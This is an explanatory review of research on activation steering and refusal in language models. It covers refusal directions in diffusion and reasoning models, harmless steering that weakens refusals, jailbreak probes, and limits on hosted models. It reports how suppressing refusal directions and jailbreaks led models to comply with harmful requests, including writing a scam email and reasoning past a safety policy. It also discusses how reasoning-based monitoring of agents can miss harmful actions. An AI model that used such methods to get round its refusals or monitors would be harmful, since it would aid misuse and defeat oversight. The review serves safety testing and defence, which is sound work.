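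*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper, Servaes and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that steering simply gets easier. When Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards the topic of body positions while answering a mathematics question, it sometimes broke off and returned to the mathematics. The experiments did not include steering towards harmful content, so they don't show whether the same mechanism would restore a refusal.

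The other result comes from *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, which tested bias. Steering moved a Llama model's rate of choosing a tempting answer between 31% and 69%. In a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the rate varied by only 5 points, with no steady trend. The paper limits this finding to its original, fixed form of steering, and the experience with fears in Llama supports that limit.

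### Models that fill in blanks

In a left-to-right chat model, each position can draw only on the text before it. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer of blanks and fills them in over many steps, and every position can draw on every other one, including later ones.

Shnaidman and colleagues tested three such models, LLaDA 8B, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA, each with 8 billion weights. They computed a refusal direction much as the 2024 study had done, suppressed it while the models wrote, and counted refusals on 100 harmful requests by searching the answers for the same twelve stock phrases. A classifier also judged whether each answer was safe. They tested two directions per model, one computed from a position before the user's request and one from a position after it, so the steered results are often ranges.

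| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Answers judged safe before | Answers judged safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 97% | 0–4% | 99% | 16–19% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 98% | 6–7% | 100% | 19–20% |
| MMaDA | 26% | 12–16% | 50% | 25–31% |

The paper's text describes a fall in LLaDA's refusal rate from about 98% to between 0% and 16%. The 16% is the result for MMaDA, which refused only about a quarter of the requests to begin with. The effect was therefore larger on the two LLaDA models than the text suggests, and much smaller on MMaDA.

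The safety classifier was essential because answers without refusal phrases could still be safe. A rival prompt-based attack also eliminated every stock refusal phrase in the LLaDA models, but the classifier still labeled 57% and 63% of the answers safe. Steering left far fewer safe answers, so it changed more than the wording. The researchers did not measure whether the unsafe answers were accurate enough to be useful.

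A direction computed from a position before the request worked about as well as one computed from a position after it. In a diffusion model, the earlier position can draw on the whole text, including the request. The same result would be very surprising in a left-to-right model, where a position before the request contains no information about it.

The original effect might come from control over the first few words alone, because a left-to-right model that has written "Sorry" is likely to continue with a refusal. The diffusion results show that refusal can depend on one direction even when a model does not write strictly from left to right, but they do not rule out a special role for the opening. LLaDA writes its answers in blocks, and steering only the early steps of the first block had about as much effect as steering the early steps of every block. The diffusion models are also still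 transformers, and the study does not separate the influence of their design from that of their training examples.

The direction transferred well between English and Chinese. When Shnaidman and colleagues applied the English direction to Chinese requests, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 97% to 1%. When they applied a Chinese direction to English requests, it fell from 86% to 3%. The paper may have swapped the two starting figures, since LLaDA had refused 97% of the English requests in the main test, but both falls exceed 80 points either way. English and Chinese are the main human languages in LLaDA's training data, so this pair was favourable for transfer.

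When the researchers applied LLaDA's direction to Llama 3 8B, nothing measurable changed. They concluded that such directions depend on the architecture. A simpler explanation is that separately trained models represent the same concept with different numbers. Telling these explanations apart would also have required testing a direction from another left-to-right model on Llama. For now, the result means that an attacker or defender has to compute the direction again for each new model.

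### How many models is "many"?

| Study | Models, with billions of weights | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8) and 3.3 (70), Gemma 2 (9), DeepSeek | Open weights | Steered hundreds of concepts, weakened refusal, detected harmful tasks |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8) and 3.3 (70), Qwen2.5 (14 and 32) | Open weights | Steered about 95% of 512 concepts in the smaller Llama |
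| *SteeringControl* | Llama 3.1 (8), Qwen 2.5 (7) | Open weights | Success varied with method, model and behaviour |
| Shnaidman and colleagues | LLaDA and MMaDA (8), Llama 3 (8) for transfer | Open weights | Refusals nearly vanished in LLaDA; no transfer to Llama |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 (70) | Open weights | Model sometimes resisted harmless steering |
| *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering* | Llama, a model distilled from R1 | Open weights | Clear effect in Llama, little in the distilled model |

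These studies cover ordinary chat models, vision-language models, reasoning models and masked diffusion models, but the range of model families is narrower than that suggests. Llama appears in every row, and Qwen, the next most common, in two. Only the diffusion study measures refusal rates for families that the 2024 study did not cover (LLaDA and MMaDA). The best-known demonstration on vision-language models is a conspiracy theory about a photograph of the Earth, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

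The models are also fairly old. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen versions with known numbers all date from 2024, and the diffusion models from 2025. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points out that Llama 3.3 70B was not a frontier model even when it came out in December 2024, and calls for experiments on resistance in larger models. The table doesn't include Llama 4 or any open-weight model released in 2026.

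UC San Diego reports that the *Science* researchers expect their steering method to work on any open-source model. That is a reasonable prediction for chat models similar to those already tested, but newer and much larger models could behave differently. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, so their results don't show how well steering would work on them.

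## Steering for harmless purposes that weakens refusals

Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when steered for harmless purposes, and often they do not. Many developers steer a model for ordinary reasons, such as to get answers in another language, a different tone, or a format that other software can read. Steering suits these jobs because it needs only a small set of contrasting examples and no retraining. Researchers had found by 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Steering looked safer because it leaves the weights unchanged and the developer can see which concept is being strengthened.

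### Random directions and harmless concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, and steered them while the models answered. They used random directions to test how well refusal withstands a meaningless disturbance, and features from a sparse autoencoder, each of which represents a recognisable concept. They tested the random directions on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion weights, and the concept directions only on Llama 3.1 8B.

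A second language model judged the answers, with instructions to label incoherent or repetitive text as safe so that such text did not count as compliance. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

The paper has two versions, and their figures differ a good deal.

| Result | First version (September 2025) | Second version (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
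| Compliance with random directions, up from 0% | 2–27% | 1–13% |
| Average for the 8B Llama model tested | 17% (Llama 3) | 4.6% (Llama 3.1) |
| Average for Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 3.8% |
| Concept directions that got past at least 5 of 100 refusals | 668 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |
| Refusals that the most effective concept direction got past | 49 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the ICLR 2026 site gives the lower range, 1–13%. The 27% in the first version matches the rate for a single category, malware and hacking, in Llama 3 8B. The second version used milder steering in its main tests to assess realistic vulnerabilities. The milder steering probably explains much of the drop, although the Llama model also changed. The later figures are a better guide to what a developer might cause by accident.

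The second version opens with a direction for Portugal. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction made it write in Portuguese, as expected, but also made it comply with harmful requests that it normally refused. The first version used France as its example.

Both versions report that concept directions raise compliance slightly more than random ones do, by 2 to 4 points in the first and 1 to 4 in the second. The first version bases this comparison on a single request, for bomb-making instructions. But in the second version's counts for Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random directions got past at least five refusals, compared with 353 of the concept directions. These counts aren't a fair comparison either, because the researchers applied the two kinds of direction at different layers. The ICLR abstract's word, "comparable", seems about right, and concept directions are no safer than random ones.

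It is hard to predict which harmful requests a steered model will answer. A steering direction that got past a refusal in one category of harm seldom did so on a random request from another, and no direction worked on every request. A developer therefore can't show that a direction is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

The researchers also tried a direction for brand identity on a public steering service, using its default settings. In one answer, Llama 3.1 8B began by saying it was not really going to write a scam email, and then wrote one. Anyone who judged that answer by its opening would probably have counted it as a refusal.

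### Overlap with the refusal direction

Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.027 between the refusal direction and the 30 concept directions that had bypassed the most refusals. Overlap with the refusal direction would be the obvious explanation for the weakened refusals, since even a direction for Portugal could have some.

The cosine between two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for the 4,096-dimensional states of Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful concept directions therefore overlap with the refusal direction about as little as random directions would, and the most effective one had a cosine of 0.005. The researchers concluded that simple overlap is not the main cause. They suggest that steering interferes with the model's nonlinear computations in a more complicated way, but they did not trace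 how.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness. They too used JailbreakBench, both with the plain requests and with simple jailbreak templates, which are stock wordings meant to get past a refusal. Steering typically moved the compliance rate by less than 15 points on the plain requests. The changes were much larger with the templates, and across all the tests they ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50.

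In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's direction and the refusal direction predicted these changes very well. With one of the templates, the correlations lay between −0.92 and −0.95, so steering along directions that pointed away from refusal raised compliance, and steering along those that pointed towards it lowered compliance. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relation. The overlap also affected how often models refused harmless requests. Steering Qwen models towards self-awareness made them refuse fewer of these requests, while steering them towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse many more.

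When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, despite the strong correlations. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers may rebuild the part they removed.

Two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), then repeated the test with a wider range of jailbreaks in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They report that steering raised average compliance from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5 14B. Removing the refusal direction lowered these rates only to 10.8% and 18.8%. Removing a different component, which they found by optimisation, lowered them to 2.3% and 7.5% and largely kept the intended effect. Steering towards a trait therefore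 does not have to weaken refusals, at least for the three traits they tested.

The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues studied traits that affect how a model deals with people, and the directions for those traits are plausibly closely related to refusal. A direction for Portugal is not, yet steering with it can still weaken refusals. A strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is therefore a good warning sign, but a cosine near zero is not evidence of safety.

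### The first words of an answer

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied the case where a developer steers a model before offering it to users and an attacker can only send it text. They tested three fairly old open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, with two steering directions that a developer might well want. One made the model more willing to answer, and they derived it from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and compliant openings. The other made the model answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and they derived it by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

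Both directions had their intended effects. Steering for willingness cut Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% and Gemma's from 18% to 1%, and steering for JSON raised the rate of valid output by 6 to 13 points. However, steering for willingness also raised Llama 3's compliance with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench from 2% to 38.5%, a much larger change than the two-point drop in its refusals of harmless requests.

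This first result is less surprising than it looks because the direction for willingness is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, even though only harmless instructions went into it. The JSON direction has no such connection to refusal, but it still raised Llama 2's compliance rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is stronger evidence that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

Jailbreaks also worked better on the steered models. One automatic attack, which keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, succeeded on 77% of requests with the original Llama 2, on 95% after steering for willingness and on 88.75% after steering for JSON. The researchers tested two other attacks on only 50 requests. JSON steering raised the success rates of these attacks from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%, or by two and three requests.

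Xiong and colleagues explain all this by the first few words of the answer. They build on the hypothesis of "shallow safety alignment" from Qi and colleagues (2024), according to which safety training acts mainly on an answer's opening. A model chooses each token in the light of those before it, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

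The first factor covers the opening $k$ tokens and the second covers the rest, given that opening. A response that opens with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help.

The first factor can have a large effect on compliance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model opens 98% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal phrase, and complies after 1% of those openings and 90% of all others. Its compliance rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 2.8%. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 60% and changes nothing else, the compliance rate rises to 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.90, or about 37%. The JSON direction could work the same way, since a JSON answer opens with a bracket and a refusal normally does not.

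To check the idea, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of the original and steered models at each token. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, then quickly settled at a lower level. So once a harmful answer is under way, the two models make largely similar predictions about how it continues.

That fits the explanation, but comparing probabilities can't establish that the opening causes the compliance. A direct test would be to steer only the first few tokens and measure how much of the effect on whole answers remains. The scam email fits the theory less well, because the model opened with a disclaimer and still complied.

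The paper's second line of evidence seems weaker to me on its face than the first because it depends on a flattened picture.

The researchers projected the models' internal states at a late layer onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. Steering for willingness moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and steering for JSON moved 58.2%. These shares are almost equal even though steering for willingness weakened refusals far more, so the map does not closely reflect the models' behaviour. Maps of this kind also distort distances.

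### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three main models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal, and measured what happened to everything else across 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as the root mean square of the changes in all the behaviours they were not trying to alter:

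$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\right)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the unsteered score on dataset $i$. Squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out but hides whether each score rose or fell, so a developer also needs the separate scores.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, a well-meant purpose, weakened its refusals and made it much more willing to agree with toxic statements. This happened even though the researchers applied the steering only to requests that resembled the intended ones. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Reasoning scores hardly changed in any of the models, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these effects.

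Siu and colleagues suspect that models store many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, so steering one concept also changes others. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) proposed a set of checks for such side effects. They test whether the steered model keeps its general abilities and whether it still refuses plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. The paper applied these checks to five methods of steering meant to reduce needless refusals, on four models. The table gives the results for versions of the methods that explicitly try to preserve refusal of harmful requests. "Safe" is the share of answers that a classifier did not judge harmful, and the changes are in percentage points across the five methods.

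| Model | Safe on direct requests, before | Change | Safe with jailbreaks, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Steering made all 20 combinations of model and method less safe against jailbreaks, although 9 became slightly safer on direct requests. Performance in general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same, except that one method badly damaged Qwen's. A developer who tested only direct requests and these general capabilities would have approved most of the models.

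### What to measure before and after

Mild steering along a random or unrelated direction reduces refusals by a few percentage points on average. This effect is small compared with that of deliberate refusal removal, which raised compliance to around 80% in the Qwen models of the 2024 study. But a developer ships one particular direction to every user, and the average over many directions is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the average compliance rate after steering was 12.5% and the highest was 51.2%.

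The unpredictability is therefore the more serious problem. A concept's name, its cosine with the refusal direction, and exam scores are all unreliable signs of whether a direction weakens refusals, so refusals have to be tested directly. Such tests are easy to run. All of these studies used open-weight models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not carry over to newer models, but those models still need to be tested.

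Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a steering direction like a software patch, testing the steered model itself and repeating the test whenever the direction, its strength or the steered layers change. The test should compare responses to the same requests with and without steering. It should include direct harmful requests, the same requests with jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because steering can also make a model refuse too much. It should also score bias, honesty and the other behaviours in *SteeringSafety* separately.

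The test needs enough harmful requests to detect a small effect. If a direction gets past refusals on 5% of harmful requests, a random sample of 20 will miss the problem about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), whereas a sample of 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. The scoring also has to suit the steered output. A program that searches for English refusal phrases would count a refusal in Portuguese as compliance, and the developer would wrongly conclude that steering had weakened refusals.

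## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before its answer. Most of the models in the earlier experiments answered immediately, so the decision to refuse had to form by the first word or two. A reasoning model can begin by writing about how to carry out a harmful request, then write that this would be illegal, and end by refusing.

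### How written reasoning could restore a refusal

When the model chooses its next word, its attention heads can draw on its own reasoning as well as the user's request. If steering has weakened the refusal signal but the model has already written that the request is illegal, later layers can use that statement to rebuild the signal.

For a request $x$, a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $y$, the probability of the answer is

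$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular chain, and the second is the chance of the answer given that chain. Steering can change either factor or both.

Some evidence that text can counteract steering comes from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model. McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic while it answered harmless questions, and it restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of runs. Off-topic text alone was enough to trigger corrections, and steering hindered them. When the researchers gave the model an off-topic opening without steering it, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. Under steering, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time.

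Reasoning also removes the protection of an early refusal. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that chains of thought tend to open with words such as "Okay" or "Alright" whether they lead to a refusal or to a harmful answer. The model's last layers favour these words so strongly that they override the signals for refusal until the reasoning is under way. A refusal therefore has to form during the reasoning, which steering can also influence. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, used steering to control habits of reasoning such as backtracking.

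### Fixed, missing and rewritten reasoning

Yang and colleagues separated the two factors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on text from its much larger R1. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model initially refused. They computed one refusal direction from states at the end of the request and another from states at the end of the reasoning, then steered the model away from refusal.

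| Reasoning in the text | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Direction from the end of the request | Up to 39% |
| Original, held fixed | Direction from the end of the reasoning | Up to 43% |
| None | Direction from the end of the request | 70% |
| New, written under steering | Direction from the end of the request | 94% |
| Written under steering, then kept | None during the answer | 48% |

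When the original reasoning was held fixed, steering could change only the answer. It overcame at most 39% or 43% of the refusals, depending on the direction. The margin of error on 100 requests is about ten points at these rates, so the two directions did about equally well. Removing the reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70% under the same kind of steering, which suggests that the original reasoning had been reducing compliance.

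Compliance rose to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The researchers then switched the steering off and kept that reasoning, to measure the effect of the text alone. The model still complied with 48% of the requests.

The compliance rates of 39%, 94% and 48% show that refusal in this model depends on both the internal state and the written text. If only the internal state mattered, changing the reasoning in the text would make no difference, and compliance would return to 0% once the steering stopped. If only the text mattered, steering could not change the answer once the reasoning was fixed. The separate effects of the state and the text add up to 87 percentage points, close to the 94 they produced together.

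The reasoning text still acts through internal states, since the model has to compute states from it. It is a separate carrier of the steering's effect because it remains after the steering has stopped. One pair of examples shows how steering can change this text when a model is asked for a defamatory article about a US president. The unsteered model wrote about evidence and harm and then declined, while the steered model's reasoning went straight to choosing a president and a headline.

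### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison doesn't include the compliance rate with neither reasoning nor steering, so some of the 70% may come from the missing reasoning alone. An empty chain of thought can also promote refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads that focus on the empty reasoning section and support refusal. If the same happens in Yang's model, the 70% understates how much the original reasoning reduced compliance.

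The starting rate of 0% also depends on how the model chose its words. Yang and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so each request had one fixed answer. In an earlier study, the same model sampled its words at random, as chatbots usually do. When researchers repeated 116 requests that it had previously refused, it gave harmful answers about 17% of the time. The model probably came close to giving harmful answers to some of the requests it refused in Yang's study too.

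The two examples the paper prints raise a doubt about the fixed-reasoning result. In both, steering produced compliance after the original reasoning, but that reasoning had already gone through possible methods at length. Steering may have succeeded mainly where the reasoning gave only weak support for refusal. One of the answers also ends by recommending that the user study security defences instead, so another judge might not have counted it as full compliance.

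Yang and colleagues warn that they did not establish whether the reasoning is faithful or causes the model's final behaviour. Swapping one whole chain of reasoning for another changed the answers, so the text has some influence. But they did not remove only the ethical arguments and measure compliance again, so the model might be responding to the arguments, the opening phrase or the general tone. All of this evidence comes from one distilled model with 8 billion parameters.

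The paper suggests suppressing the chain of thought when a monitor detects a refusal signal in the internal states, so that no attacker can exploit the reasoning. Its results only partly support this defence. Suppression might help against an attacker who steers the reasoning, since compliance was 94% with steered reasoning and 70% without reasoning. But it would increase compliance where the reasoning was sound, because compliance was only 39% with the original chains.

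### The "caution" direction

In the earlier study, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) compared the model's internal states on harmful requests it refused with its states on harmful requests it answered. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would refuse better from states early in the reasoning than from states at the end of the request. The difference between the two groups' average states was strongest in passages about law and ethics, so they called it the "caution" direction.

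They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a specific and convincing harmful answer. Suppressing caution throughout raised the average score from almost 0 to 0.78. Suppressing it only while the model wrote its reasoning raised the score to 0.69. Adding caution lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.24 on requests the model had answered.

In Yamaguchi's study, steering the reasoning alone therefore achieved nearly 90% of the full effect, compared with about half in Yang's (48% against 94%). The two studies used different directions and measures, but the difference in design probably matters too. Yang and colleagues had the unsteered model read the steered text, so it computed new states for every word. Yamaguchi and colleagues stopped steering at the end of the reasoning, so the model could presumably still draw on the altered states stored for those words when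 it answered. Their 0.69 may therefore reflect the influence of both the text and the stored states.

The studies also seem to disagree about directions taken from the end of the request. Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a score of only 0.06 with one, while Yang and colleagues reached 94% compliance. The results probably differ because the directions were built from different kinds of examples. Yang's direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a difference the model can represent before it starts to reason, whereas Yamaguchi's separates two groups of harmful requests by an outcome that was not yet settled at that point. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested their direction at only one layer, and a later test at the best layer gave a score of 0.29.

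### Larger models and other kinds of training

That later test comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a 2026 rewrite of the same study. The rewrite covers four models, three of which learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, was also trained with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering.

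The researchers sampled five chains of thought for each of about 2,400 requests, and five answers for each chain. If the chain affects refusal, answers that follow the same chain should vary less than answers to the same request in general. Fixing the chain lowered the average spread in scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in the distilled Llama and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS.

Small samples exaggerate this effect. If a model complied with a request 5% of the time regardless of its reasoning, five answers would on average show only about half the spread of 25. The drop in GPT-OSS is far too large to be explained by sample size. For the distilled Llama, the results on some individual requests leave little doubt that the effect is real. For one request, two of the five chains led to full compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

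The outcome seems to be determined at different points in the two models. In a selected set of requests where the chain decided the outcome, the first sentence often settled it in the distilled Llama. Chains that opened by describing a request from someone else usually ended in refusal, while chains that took up the task in the first person more often ended in compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS, the outcome formed more gradually. The researchers suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as it, although the models also differ in size. If they are right, Yang's results may not carry over to models that learned to reason in other ways.

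Suppressing a refusal direction still worked to some extent in all four. The table gives the share of 487 test requests that were refused, which Yamaguchi and colleagues defined as an average score below 0.4.

| Model | Before | After, direction from the end of the request | After, direction from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
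| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The intervention was less complete than these figures suggest. On 24 requests that every model had always refused, GPT-OSS averaged only 0.52 or 0.56 after the intervention, depending on the direction used. These models' scores on difficult reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas ordinary chat models' exam scores hardly changed. With one of the directions, about 40% of GPT-OSS's attempts at those 24 requests never finished, and some ran into endless loops or gibberish.

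In one pair of answers, the unmodified GPT-OSS quickly identified a request as forbidden under its policy. After the intervention, it reasoned that the user might be a scientist, and then answered. Its reasoning still mentioned the need for care, so its policy training had not entirely disappeared, but that training no longer led to a refusal.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3 14B, where suppressing the refusal direction raised compliance from 11% to 91%. These tests are most like the one in which Yang's model wrote its reasoning under steering. They confirm that changing a model's internal state can overcome refusal in somewhat larger reasoning models, but they don't repeat the comparison between fixed, missing and rewritten reasoning. The largest model tested has 20 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in R1.

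Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3 4B, with and without reasoning, to decline more or fewer requests, including ambiguous, unanswerable and harmful ones. The pattern of effects was nearly identical in the two modes, with an average correlation of 0.94 for requests the model should decline. This does not rule out that reasoning resists steering, because the model wrote its reasoning while being steered, so the text could change along with the internal state. The correlation could also be high even if the rates differed between the two modes.

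Itai and colleagues also found that directions had larger effects when the harmful and harmless examples were closely matched requests than when they came from unrelated collections. Yang used unrelated collections, so a more precise direction might have overcome the fixed reasoning more often than 39% to 43% of the time.

Even without steering, a chain of thought can contain good reasons to refuse and still lead to a harmful answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal measure of the intention to refuse and found that it dropped suddenly near the end of the reasoning. The paper traced the drop to particular attention heads.

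### What agents might inherit from their reasoning

None of these steering experiments tested agents, so their consequences for agents have to be inferred. An agent may reason before every action, and its software may pass that reasoning, or notes based on it, to later steps. Steering during only one step could then leave text that favours compliance, as in the test where compliance stayed at 48% after the steering stopped. Discarding the reasoning after each step would remove that influence, but also any earlier argument for refusing.

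A long task also gives a steered agent more chances to return to refusing. If the chance were 5% at each step and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 steps would be about 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). But the steps are unlikely to be independent, because each compliant step adds text that makes the next one more likely to comply, so the real figure could be much lower. The agent might also refuse only after it had sent a message or deleted a file.

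Someone who monitors an agent by its reasoning could miss harmful behavior or raise a false alarm. In Yang's fixed-reasoning tests, harmful answers followed reasoning that had originally preceded a refusal. In another case, the unsteered model listed several ways to break into an email account and then declined to help. Checking the proposed action as well as the reasoning should catch more of these mismatches.

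*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, notes that systems which turn images and instructions directly into movement increasingly work without explicit plans. When there is no written plan to check, a system's internal states are one of the few places where anyone can inspect a decision before the system acts.

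## Models that run on a company's own servers

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can't read or edit the internal states behind an answer. The researchers who suppressed refusals in Llama, Qwen and Gemma could do both because they ran the models themselves, so their results don't directly cover hosted models. A hosted model's internal state can still change in several ways. At a given layer, the state is

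$$h = f_W(x) + v$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $W$ the weights, $f_W$ the computation up to that layer, and $v$ any vector that steering adds. A user chooses only $x$. The company can also choose $v$, and someone who tampers with the memory of its machines might be able to change $W$.

### What a prompt does to the internal state

Text alone can weaken a model's refusal signal, as one string of characters did in Qwen 1.8B. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal state after reading a prompt can predict if a jailbreak will work. They built 10,800 attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 jailbreak methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They recorded each model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a small classifier, or probe, to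 predict from that state whether the answer would be harmful.

Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for Ministral 8B and two Llama models, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. When Kirch and colleagues left one jailbreak method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, accuracy typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral still did well. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal features.

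The probes may also have learned to recognise the method instead of the reason it works. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time, another succeeds 10% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe could be right 90% of the time just by recognising the method, but it would have no basis for predicting whether a third method would succeed. Success rates did differ widely between methods. In Qwen, the median method succeeded on 10% of requests and the best on more than 60%.

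The researchers therefore used the probes to change the models' states on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Pushing the states towards those of successful jailbreaks nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Gemma, for example, wrote a fake fundraising appeal that it had previously declined to write. Pushing the other way reduced harmful answers about as well as additional safety training did. The probes changed how often the models complied, so they must have picked up something that influences compliance, not just signs of a jailbreak method. Nonlinear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which is further evidence that a single direction doesn't fully describe how models handle harmful requests.

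An older study, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), directly compared steering with text as ways to change how Llama 2 13B represented the person making a request, for instance as selfish or altruistic. The text consisted of statements about the user placed before the request. The test started with 100 harmful requests, which another model reworded to sound less blatant. The unaltered Llama answered 39% of the reworded requests. The rewording had made about a tenth of them harmless, and Llama answered nearly all of those, so it answered closer to 30% of the harmful ones.

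Steering the model away from representing the user as selfish raised the overall rate from 39% to 52%. Describing the user in text had weaker and less consistent effects. Of the four favourable descriptions, only "curious" clearly raised the rate, while most unfavourable ones lowered it. The descriptions also made the model refuse more harmless requests, whereas steering mainly affected harmful ones. Telling the model to comply made almost no difference. The researchers speculate that the model is suspicious of people who vouch for themselves.

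The 13-point gain from steering is modest evidence. With 100 requests, it is not far outside the margin of error, and the researchers reported the most effective combination of persona and layer. Their human raters also agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful. The weak effect of text doesn't show the most a user could achieve with a prompt, because the text tested consisted of simple statements. The best jailbreak in Kirch's collection succeeded on more than 90% of requests to Ministral.

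Ghandeharioun and colleagues also decoded text from the model's earlier layers and recovered responses to 56% of the requests. A model can therefore hold harmful content internally while writing a refusal. Someone with the weights can look for that content, but a user of a hosted model receives only the final text.

Hosted models also compute their answers from internal states, so a jailbreak that makes the model itself write a harmful answer must change those states. But the change may not lie along a refusal direction like the one in Llama or Qwen. The probes often failed on a new jailbreak method within the same model, so there is little reason to expect the same features in a different one. The public can't check, because only the provider can record a hosted model's internal states.

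Someone who can only send text is also limited to the internal states that some prompt can produce, whereas steering can add any vector. For a given hosted model, some prompt may have the same effect as suppressing the refusal direction, but experiments on open models can't show that one exists.
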